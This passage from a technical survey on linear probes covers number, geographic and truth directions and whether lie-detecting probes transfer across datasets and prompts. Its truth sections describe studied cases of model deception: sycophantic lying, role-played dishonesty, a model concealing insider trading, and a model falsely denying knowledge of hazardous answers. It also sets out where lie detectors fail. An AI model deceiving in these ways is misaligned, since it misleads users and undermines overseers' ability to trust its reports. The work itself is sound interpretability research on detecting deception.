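*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared activations for the numbers 1 to 9 across different types of sentence, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three." In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of variation in one type of sentence usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. For closely related types, such as naming the next number and naming the previous one, the figure was 36–42%. These figures include variation from the wording of the sentences, so they probably understate how much the number directions overlap.

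The arrangement of the numbers varied much less between sentence types than its orientation did. Hu and colleagues shifted, rotated and uniformly rescaled the nine points from one sentence type to match those from another. The mismatch averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077–0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. They also report correlations of 0.80–0.90 between types under a more flexible linear mapping, but that method can produce high correlations by chance when there are only a few dozen activations. The close match after rotation is consistent with Javidnia's proposal that a feature can be a family of different vectors linked by maps between regions.

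Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied how models represent membership in a larger category, such as Osaka being part of Japan. They fitted separate linear maps for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, then tested each map on the other domains. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps remained fairly accurate at identifying categories in many other domains, but using a map to change the model's answer worked best in the domain it was fitted on and, for some pairs of domains, almost never worked.

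Shafran and Geva (2026) found similar variation in effects in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. They estimated the direction that best promotes a concept in each context, and in most of their models the directions for different contexts had cosine similarities below 0.2.

### A setting that varies continuously

Digits and fingers are separate settings, but a setting can also change gradually. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the curve, so it had in effect inferred the mean and the spread. The researchers then looked for the mean in the model's activations, using lists with means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, all with a standard deviation of 100.

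At each layer they trained a classifier that has one vector for each of the nine means and chooses the mean whose vector has the largest dot product with the activation. Its accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. Guessing would give 0.11. The vectors also changed smoothly with the mean, and the researchers could estimate the vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400. They call such a family of vectors a *linear field probe*, a term from Yocum and others.

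Each probe worked only near the means it was trained on. Sarfati and colleagues took a first-layer probe that separates a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 and applied it to 350 and 400, then to 400 and 450, and so on. Its accuracy fell as the means got further from those it was trained on. They interpret this as a sign that the activations lie on a curve and that no single direction is valid throughout.

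The fall in accuracy is weak evidence for this, because a fixed threshold could cause it even if the activations lay on a straight line. A probe that separates 300 from 350 with a cut-off at 325 would classify both 400 and 450 as 350. A fairer test would reset the threshold for each pair of means, as Sonthalia and colleagues did for each setting. Plots of the activations, which visibly bend, are better evidence, and so are the steering results. Moving activations in a straight line from the average for 300 towards the average for 700 spread the predictions too widely along the way, while following the curve kept the spread closer to 100.

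The steps from 300 to 350 and from 600 to 650 are also different changes in the same quantity, so there can be a bend between them even if each value means the same thing in every context. An appendix tests the role of context more directly by varying the spread as well as the mean. If a change in the mean moved activations the same way at every spread, the researchers could predict the average activations for any combination by adding the shift for its mean to the shift for its spread. These predictions clearly missed the real averages, so in this model the direction in which activations move when the mean changes depends on the spread.

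### Rainfall and elevation from satellite data

*Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (Rahman, Barrett and Last, 2026) compared directions across a map. AlphaEarth is a Google model that summarises satellite and other data about a place as a vector of 64 numbers. The researchers used 12.1 million of these vectors from the contiguous United States and trained linear probes to predict properties such as rainfall and elevation. They trained *global* probes on the whole country, *regional* probes on five parts of it, and *local* probes on the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 500 locations, typically an area 25–50 km across.

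The global probes explained 84% of the variance in rainfall and 98% in elevation. The local rainfall probes explained a median of 93% within their own areas. But the local and global directions had little in common:

| Property | Cosine similarity of local and global directions |
|---|---|
| Rainfall | 0.14 |
| Temperature | 0.21 |
| Vegetation | 0.28 |
| Elevation | 0.36 |
| Random directions | 0.10 |

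These are absolute values, so they can't show whether any local direction was reversed.

AlphaEarth thus has a good nationwide reading direction for elevation even though the best local directions differ from it. The two kinds of probe solve different problems. A nationwide rainfall probe has to separate deserts from rainforests. Within 50 km, rainfall may vary with height on a mountainside and with distance from the sea on a coast, and a local probe can use whichever cue predicts rainfall there. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this explanation alongside their own, that the embedding space is strongly curved.

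A high nationwide score also doesn't guarantee that the global direction works locally. If a probe explains 84% of the variance in rainfall nationwide, its typical error is 40% of the national standard deviation (√0.16 = 0.4), which could be more than all the variation in rainfall within 50 km.

The researchers also tried to change a property using the local directions. They moved a location's vector by one standard deviation along a direction, found the nearest real location, and measured how much the property had changed. Moving along the probes' directions changed it by an average of only 0.007 standard deviations. Moving along whichever main axis of local variation correlated most with the property changed it by 0.073, ten times as much but still very little, even though the probes were better at reading the properties.

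### Noise and the choice of settings

Researchers need to know whether two samples from the *same* setting give the same direction before they treat a low cosine similarity between settings as evidence of local directions. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) tested this for sentiment in four language models. They split pairs of pleased and annoyed messages into two halves by topic and estimated a direction from each half. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.74–0.87 in English, 0.59–0.76 in Hausa and 0.10–0.40 in Yoruba. Probes could still classify the Yoruba messages better than chance, so an unstable direction doesn't mean the concept is missing.

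Said and colleagues give a formula for how much such noise should lower the measured similarity between two languages. If the directions estimated from two halves of a sample have a cosine similarity of r, the reliability of the direction from the full sample is 2r/(1 + r). If two languages had the same true direction, the expected cosine similarity between their estimates would be the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For an English r of 0.8 and a Yoruba r of 0.1, the reliabilities are 0.89 and 0.18, so the expected similarity is only 0.4. The formula assumes independent errors, and Said and colleagues treat the result as a rough reference point rather than a strict limit.

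Noise of this kind can't explain the most fragmented results for number. With 100 pairs per setting and scores of 0.45 or more within settings, two estimates of the same direction should have a cosine similarity above 0.9. In the transformer trained on labels, the similarity for dots and fingers was below 0.1. The AlphaEarth comparison is less secure, because each local probe fits 64 weights to only 100 points. Training two probes on different points from the same area would show how much of the apparent rotation comes from noise.

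The answer can also depend on which settings researchers compare. In MAE, the clean → dirty directions for kitchens and rooms have a corrected cosine similarity of about 0.88, as expected, since a kitchen is a kind of room. A study of only those two settings would have found nearly one direction for dirt. But the direction for swimming pools has a similarity of only about 0.35 with each of them.

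## Whether truth probes carry over to new subjects

Researchers have most often used truth to test whether directions for reading a network's activations carry over to new subjects, partly because a truth probe that worked on every subject could serve as a lie detector.

### The first claim of a general truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected sets of simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and concluded that large enough language models represent truth linearly. One of their three lines of evidence was that probes trained on one set also worked on others. For example, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about the English meanings of Spanish words, in both the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

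Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested whether wording alone could explain such results. A classifier that saw only the words and letter sequences in each statement scored 97–99% on the number comparisons, so a probe's high accuracy there is weak evidence that the model represents truth. The same kind of classifier, trained on the comparisons and tested on the Spanish statements, scored 49%, no better than guessing, so the probes must have picked up something beyond these surface cues. The probes had learned from both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, which matters because probes trained on only one form often fail on its negation or opposite.

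Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a truth direction might form. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, a model can predict the next words better if it can tell which kind of text it is reading. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on data with this property. It first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false statements linearly. This simple experiment does not show whether a large model would use the same direction for geography and arithmetic.

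### Seven tasks and seven probes

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, concluded that a truth probe trained on one task would not carry over to others. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets: TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), BioASQ (biology), SVAMP (simple arithmetic) and GSM8K (harder maths problems). Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict correctness from the last-layer activation at the end of the answer.

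Probes transferred well among the three general-knowledge datasets, but AUROC dropped substantially for most other combinations. The biology and maths probes were especially isolated. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and NQ probes, which transferred well, had a similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59.

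Azizian and colleagues use the term "near-orthogonal" loosely, applying it to cosine similarities below 0.5. Two random vectors with 3,584 entries, the size of these activations, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.017 (1/√3584). A similarity of 0.3 would be far above that and would suggest that two tasks share part of a direction.

They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero, and compared which entries of the activation each probe used. TriviaQA and NQ shared more than 30% of these entries, while most pairs of datasets shared less than 15%. Low overlap can exaggerate how much two probes differ, because different entries can carry the same information. If entries 5 and 900 always rise and fall together, one sparse probe might use only entry 5 and another only entry 900. The two probes would have no entries in common and a cosine similarity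 of 0, but they would give the same reading on every input.

The activations for most tasks also formed separate clusters in different regions, and within a cluster the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. This doesn't rule out a shared truth direction, because the drawings and photographs in the earlier example also occupied different regions, and one direction could still measure size in both.

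Another difference is that Azizian and colleagues' probes predict whether the model's own answer is right, while Marks and Tegmark's predict whether a given statement is true. A model might represent its own wrong answer as true, and the probe would then have to rely on something else, such as the model's confidence. Signs of confidence could easily differ between recalling a name and solving a maths problem.

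### Harder statements and different prompts

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used given statements and found better transfer between maths and facts than the previous study did. They trained a probe on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B. The probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about which country a city is in, including negated and combined statements. Maths may therefore have been isolated in the previous study partly because predicting one's own errors differs from judging a statement.

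Transfer failed when the statements required more steps, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on the same kind of statement about two cities scored 0.57 on these lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore contain linear information about the truth of the longer statements, but the first probe did not capture it. Even probes trained and tested on the same kind of sum did much worse when the sums had two or three arithmetic operations instead of one.

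Poulis and colleagues found that the prompt also mattered. They trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two sets of probes were almost perpendicular, and in some layers they scored much lower on the version they weren't trained on. Probes trained with differently worded questions were well aligned with each other. This suggests that asking the model to judge a statement changes where it represents the result more than the wording of the question does.

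### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile these findings by proposing that a model's truth directions range from ones that work on every subject to ones that work on only one. Most of their experiments used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with activations averaged over the words of the model's answer.

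They assembled statements of five kinds:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle has three sides."
- **Empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- **Logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- **Fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- **Ethical:** judgements of whether an action is wrong.

They added two kinds of lie. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model a science or maths question without context, then asked it again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. The honest examples had the same question and expert, but the expert favoured the model's original answer.

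For *expectation-inverted lying*, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They counted true statements as lies and false ones as honest, because the user expected falsehoods.

Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Transfer to other kinds varied greatly:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
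| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Either kind of lie | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All of them together | Each of them | Close to the best single probe |

The labels explain at least part of the 0.28 score, even though it looks like the result of a direction that reverses its meaning. In the expectation-inverted data, "lie" means a true statement, so a probe that learned to detect literal truth there would label true statements as lies everywhere else and score below 0.5. Reversing this probe's output would give an AUROC of about 0.72, so it probably did learn something about literal truth.

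The opposite test is harder to explain this way. If the probes for ordinary truth had still tracked literal truth under the dishonest-person prompt, they would have scored close to 0 on the inverted labels. They scored about 0.55, so under that prompt they tracked neither literal truth nor the inverted labels.

The way the statements were written may help explain why the probes transferred well among the five kinds of truth. Another language model wrote most of the statements, and it made some of the false ones by adding "not" or changing a number. Ying and colleagues filtered the statements by hand but acknowledge that generating them this way could introduce misleading cues. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset and used a different format, so transfer to and from them is better evidence that the probes learned more than the style of the false statements.

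### Why plain cosine similarity misleads

Plain cosine similarity predicted transfer poorly in these experiments. It was near 0 for most pairs of datasets, including some with excellent transfer. It is a poor predictor because it treats every dimension equally, although activations vary a lot along some dimensions and barely at all along others. A probe's weight on a dimension that barely varies has almost no effect on its output, but it still affects the cosine.

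Suppose two probes are w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their dot product is 1 − 9 = −8 and both have length √10, so their cosine similarity is −0.8. They seem to be nearly opposite. But suppose the first coordinate of the data has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, as with these four activations:

| Activation | Reading of w_A | Reading of w_B |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 13 | 7 |
| (10, −1) | 7 | 13 |
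| (−10, 1) | −7 | −13 |
| (−10, −1) | −13 | −7 |

The two probes agree on the sign every time. Ying and colleagues therefore use a weighted version, called *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the data on which the probes are being compared. The coordinates are uncorrelated here, so Σ multiplies each term by the variance of its coordinate. The numerator is 100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × (−3) = 91. The same sum for each probe with itself is 100 + 9 = 109, so the weighted similarity is 91/109, or about 0.83. This is the correlation between the two columns of readings.

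Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for plain cosine similarity. A follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found an R² above 0.93 for several layers and models, and for gender classification and general language tasks as well as truth. On the general language tasks, plain cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance.

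The follow-up also explains why the fit is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average readings for the two classes in the new dataset, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the readings in each class follow a bell curve, the probe's AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new dataset's own probe separates the classes almost perfectly, the weighted similarity between the two probes is about s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities depend only on s, and they level off at similar rates:

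| Gap s | AUROC | Weighted similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The weighted similarity is therefore close to a restatement of the transfer score. Calculating it requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly. The weighted similarity can't predict whether a probe will work on a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of yet.

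It does show that perpendicular probes are weak evidence for separate truth directions, which weakens the geometric part of Azizian and colleagues' argument. Their finding that probes fail to transfer still holds, because transfer scores do not depend on any measure of similarity.

The match is weaker in other settings. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had a model play honest and deceptive roles on ten families of questions, and built a lie-detecting direction from each family. The weighted similarity explained 67% of the variance in how well each family's direction worked on other datasets, compared with 41% for the plain version. These directions were differences of averages, which the theory fits less well than it fits trained probes.

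### General and specific directions

To look for directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues removed information from the activations in stages:

1. They trained a probe on all the datasets together, which gave a unit vector v.
2. They replaced each activation x with x − (x·v)v, which removes everything along v.
3. They trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process to get several perpendicular directions that worked on every dataset.
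4. They did the same for directions shared by smaller groups of datasets.
5. Finally, they trained probes on one dataset at a time, using only what remained.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on an insider-trading scenario, in which a model conceals what it has done. The next few also worked across the datasets. Most directions from the last step were accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others.

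So even without the shared directions, the model's activations contained information that distinguished true from false within a single dataset. This is good evidence for local reading directions, but it doesn't show that each one represents a local kind of truth. A probe trained on one dataset can use anything that differs between its true and false examples, such as a topic that appears more often in the false ones.

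In a second experiment, the researchers erased all the linear information about one kind of truth and retrained the probes for the others. The retrained probes still worked perfectly on their own data, but would have failed if all kinds of truth used one direction. They transferred to only some of the remaining kinds, although transfer should have been unchanged if each kind had an unrelated direction. In a simple model fitted to all the scores, most of the information was in directions shared by three to six datasets, which supports partial sharing.

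### What chat training changes

Further training can change how general a model's truth direction is. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have only been trained to predict text, with versions also trained to act as chat assistants. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. The drop for Llama 8B was similar, from 0.74 to 0.59.

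Chat training thus seems to separate sycophantic lies from other falsehoods, although transfer was far from perfect even before it. For two Qwen models, the result held only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so it may depend partly on how they trained the probes. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but their comparison shows only that the two changes occur together.

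### Reading truth and steering towards it

Ying and colleagues also added their directions to the activations of Llama 8B. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured how much adding each direction changed the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

Directions specific to one dataset raised the log odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log odds by 0.07, reducing the odds by about 7%. It raised the probability of both answers, but it raised that of the wrong answer more.

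The researchers conclude that general directions may be enough for monitoring but that steering requires specific ones. The experiment supports this only modestly, because the effects were small and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions learned from factual datasets. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. A fairer test would also steer on sycophantic, ethical and fictional questions, where a factual direction might lose its advantage.

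A general direction that can be used to read truth but not to steer the model is unsurprising in any case. In the earlier example, e₁ + e₂ could be used to read a concept without being its change direction in either region.

### Whether a joint probe is stitched together

Azizian and colleagues take failed transfer as evidence that the representation of truth is specific to each task. Ying and colleagues reply that a probe trained on one dataset can mix general and local directions, so it may fail on other datasets even though a general direction exists. Their joint probe shows that a single vector can work on every dataset.

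But a joint probe could work by combining unrelated local directions, as e₁ + e₂ does. By the earlier count, a vector with 8,192 entries could in principle do this for up to 4,096 datasets. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations vary along fewer than 100 dimensions, but 100 would be enough for about 50 datasets, and they had ten. Variation within each dataset makes the real task harder, but on either view it isn't very surprising that a probe works on ten datasets it was trained on.

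Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven tasks, and it did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. Adding the separate probes together worked about as well. The sum of several vectors that point the same way also points that way, so this doesn't support their argument that the probes must be nearly perpendicular because the sum would have done badly if they had overlapped much. The result is compatible with both views, so even their data don't rule out a single reading direction for all seven tasks.

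A better test is to train the probe on all but one of the datasets and score it on the one left out. That dataset played no part in training, so if the probe still works on it, the datasets probably share a direction. *When Benchmarks Lie (2026)* uses this method for classifiers that detect malicious prompts.

The number of training datasets matters too. Suppose each dataset's truth direction has a shared part and a local part, as in the earlier calculation for CLIP, and the shared part makes up a fraction c of its squared length. If we average the directions from k datasets, the local parts shrink relative to the shared one. The average has a cosine similarity of

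c / √(c + (1 − c)/k)

with the direction in a new dataset. With c = 0.2, this is 0.2 for one training dataset, 0.32 for four and 0.4 for sixteen. With c = 0 it stays at 0, however many datasets we add. Rising scores on held-out data therefore suggest that something is shared. A failure is harder to interpret, because the shared part may be small or the training data too few.

The results so far are mixed. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially whichever task was held out. They then used labelled examples from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the other six probes, but this also fell short. A more complex detector, which sent different inputs to different sub-networks, did no better than a single linear probe. On held-out tasks, the ordinary probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average. A much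 more cautious threshold reduced this to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

Al Zami and colleagues found more encouraging results for lies. They tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B using six sets of honest and dishonest answers. Probes trained on one set had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that set and 0.732 on the others. Probes trained on five sets averaged 0.850 on the sixth. Without one especially difficult set, the average on unseen sets rose to 0.758 for probes trained on one set and 0.915 for probes trained on all but the held-out set. Ying and colleagues also cite work by Junteng Liu and others, in which training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer to new tasks.

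More variety doesn't always help, though. When Al Zami and colleagues pooled all 150 of their role-play questions, the resulting direction had an average AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.911 for the best single family of questions.

A fair test also needs a held-out dataset that doesn't share superficial cues with the training data. *Rift (2026)* trained probes on a small model's lies about geography, science or history, and each probe scored 1.000 on the other two subjects. But the answers shared a surface structure, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise it.

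Al Zami and colleagues tested a role-play direction that relied on such a cue, mostly detecting denials of knowledge rather than lies. In the difficult set, the model often claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. The direction scored 0.912 on the whole set. When they kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", which included both lies and honest replies, its score fell to 0.721. That is within the range they found for random directions, which extended to 0.733.

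### Code, places and languages

Transfer is uneven for other concepts as well. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction that separates correct programs from faulty ones. They then used it to choose the correct program from four candidates, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. HumanEval contains short, self-contained Python problems, while BigCodeBench requires the use of external libraries. The researchers took directions from the same benchmark, from another collection of Python problems called MBPP+, and from problems written by a language model:

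| Model and test | Same benchmark | MBPP+ | Model-written problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HumanEval | 64.6% | 55.1% | 60.9% |
| OpenCoder, HumanEval | 65.4% | 71.0% | 70.5% |
| Mistral, BigCodeBench | 73.5% | 36.3% | 24.6% |
| OpenCoder, BigCodeBench | 74.8% | 41.1% | 28.4% |

These figures use one good setting for each benchmark. With other settings, Mistral's direction from MBPP+ reached 60.0% on BigCodeBench, so part of the failure comes from where and how the researchers read the activations. Still, the correctness directions transferred much better to HumanEval than to BigCodeBench. The researchers also tried removing irrelevant differences by using pairs of programs that differed only in a single fault. The resulting directions accurately separated other such pairs on BigCodeBench, but did not carry over to choosing among its ordinary candidates.

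Garg re-examined a study by Gurnee and Tegmark that predicted the coordinates of locations in New York City from Llama 2's activations. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole boroughs out of the training data, their probes did only slightly better than chance on those boroughs. Even with no boroughs left out, the probes explained 22% of the variance in the 7-billion-parameter model and 36% in the 70-billion-parameter one, while the spelling of the names alone explained 33%. This is little evidence for a direction that means "north" throughout the city. For places around the world, the probes did much better than spelling, explaining 88–91% of the variance compared with 61%.

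Whether a probe carries over to other languages depends on the concept and the language of the training data. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models (2026)*, a probe trained to recognise grammatical Swedish in a small Llama model scored only 0.52–0.59 on Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. Probes trained on English transferred better, perhaps because English dominates the model's representations.

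Negation transfers much better, though the evidence comes from steering, not probes. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) took a negation direction from English and used it in four languages, including English. Adding the direction introduced a negation in 48–100% of cases, depending on the model and language, and removing it eliminated a negation in 77–99%.

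## Directions that reverse with context

A probe that fails on new data usually scores near chance, but occasionally it scores far below because it puts the two classes in the wrong order. This reversal may mean that the same direction stands for "true" in one context and "false" in another, which would be strong evidence for local meaning, but it can also come from a poor label, as with the Othello network mentioned earlier. A better label removes the reversal completely in Othello and mostly removes it for negated sentences. It is less clear that any label removes it for long conversations.

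### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc changes the colour of any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied the Othello network, a small GPT-style model that had learned to produce legal moves with no information about the board or the rules. Nonlinear probes could recover the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations, but linear probes did much worse. The network seemed to track the board without having directions for the colours.

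Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but replaced the colours with the labels "mine" and "yours". These are the accuracies at three of the network's eight layers, which they number from 0:

| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
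| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

The first probe's score of 75% suggests that it learned almost nothing about colour. Discs cover a little over half of the board on average over a whole game. A probe that correctly identified every empty square but assigned disc colours at random would therefore be right about 73% of the time.

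The new label also explains why the linear probe could not do better. For a square with a disc on it, let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on odd moves, when black plays, and −1 on even moves. The disc is black when s·t is +1. If the activation contains s along a fixed direction, that direction indicates black on odd moves and white on even moves, so the two cancel out for a linear probe trained on both. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying s by t.

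There are good reasons to think "mine" and "yours" are more than convenient names. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's, not on their colours. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions, that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

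They then tested whether the directions affect the network's moves. In 1,000 positions, they changed the state of a square by adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector at each layer, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. When the change flipped a disc, the predictions averaged 0.10 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When it erased a disc, the average was 0.02, compared with 2.73. The interventions also worked in the second half of the game, where the average was 0.11.

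With the new label, the same directions work for both reading and steering throughout the game. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because the context changes in a fixed pattern that anyone can work out by counting moves.

### Sentences with "not" in them

A probe for truth can reverse when a sentence contains the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. These probes were small neural networks, not linear classifiers. The researchers then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true. The ranges cover three late layers:

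| Subject | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated, after training on negations from the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes for scientific facts did worse than guessing on negated statements, but better than they would have done by ignoring the word "not". Ignoring it would have turned every correct answer into a wrong one, so they would have been right about 18% of the time.

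Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a property that only correlates with truth in the training data. Their candidates included "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe for any of these would have done well on the original statements.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional part of activation space. One direction, t_G, represents truth in general. The other, t_P, also separates true from false statements but reverses when the statement is negated.

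A simplified version shows how this works. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else in the activation,

activation = τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.5), so that they are perpendicular and have squared lengths of 1 and 2.25. The four kinds of statement then give these activations and scores:

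| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score on t_G + t_P | Score on t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

A probe trained only on ordinary statements is likely to end up near t_G + t_P, because the average true statement in its training data differs from the average false one by 2(t_G + t_P). A probe along t_G + t_P scores 3.25τ on ordinary statements but −1.25τ on negated ones, so it misclassifies every negated statement. A probe along t_G alone scores τ on both kinds.

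In this example, truth therefore has a global reading direction but no global change direction. Going from false to true moves the activation by (2, 3) for ordinary statements and (2, −3) for negated ones. These changes have a cosine similarity of −5/13, or about −0.38.

The product τ·p also has a simple meaning, which is whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed. It is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both statements about Australia. If this description is right, even the direction that seems to reverse has one consistent meaning.

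Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in several Llama and Gemma models and used it to build a lie detector trained only on simple statements. *Truth is Universal* reports that the detector was 95% accurate in realistic scenarios where the model itself told the lies, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear classifier. This is good evidence for a general direction, because the scenarios were very different from the training data. But the number of dimensions may not always be two. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) links the number to what a small model knows.

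### How the reversal changes from layer to layer

In the simplified formula, the probe t_G + t_P gives a negated statement a score of τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²). The probe therefore reverses if t_P is longer than t_G, gives no information if they are equally long, and works if t_G is longer. A network could fix the reversal by lengthening t_G or shortening t_P from one layer to the next.

Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a separate probe at each layer on ordinary statements about cities, then tested it on negated ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on ordinary statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they ranked false statements above true ones nearly every time. By the middle layers, the probes worked well on both kinds of statement.

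They also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each direction. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share then shrank. These shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the two vectors in the formula, so the formula correctly predicts a reversal at layer 7 that ends somewhere after layer 12.

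Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing, not as a universal property of truth directions. They describe what the early probes detect as a surface feature. On this reading, the early layers represent whether Paris and France go together, and later layers combine this with the word "not".

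This account doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results. Their probes failed at layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, by which point the repair should have been complete. The older model may have handled negation less well, or their more flexible probes may have picked up other patterns in the training data. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and all their negated statements were about the locations of cities.

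### Facts that flip during a conversation

Context can also change what a model should treat as true. After "All the shops in town are closed today", the statement "The bakery is open" is less likely to be true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that probe readings in four models responded to premises like this, but that context that should have made no difference also had a sizeable effect.

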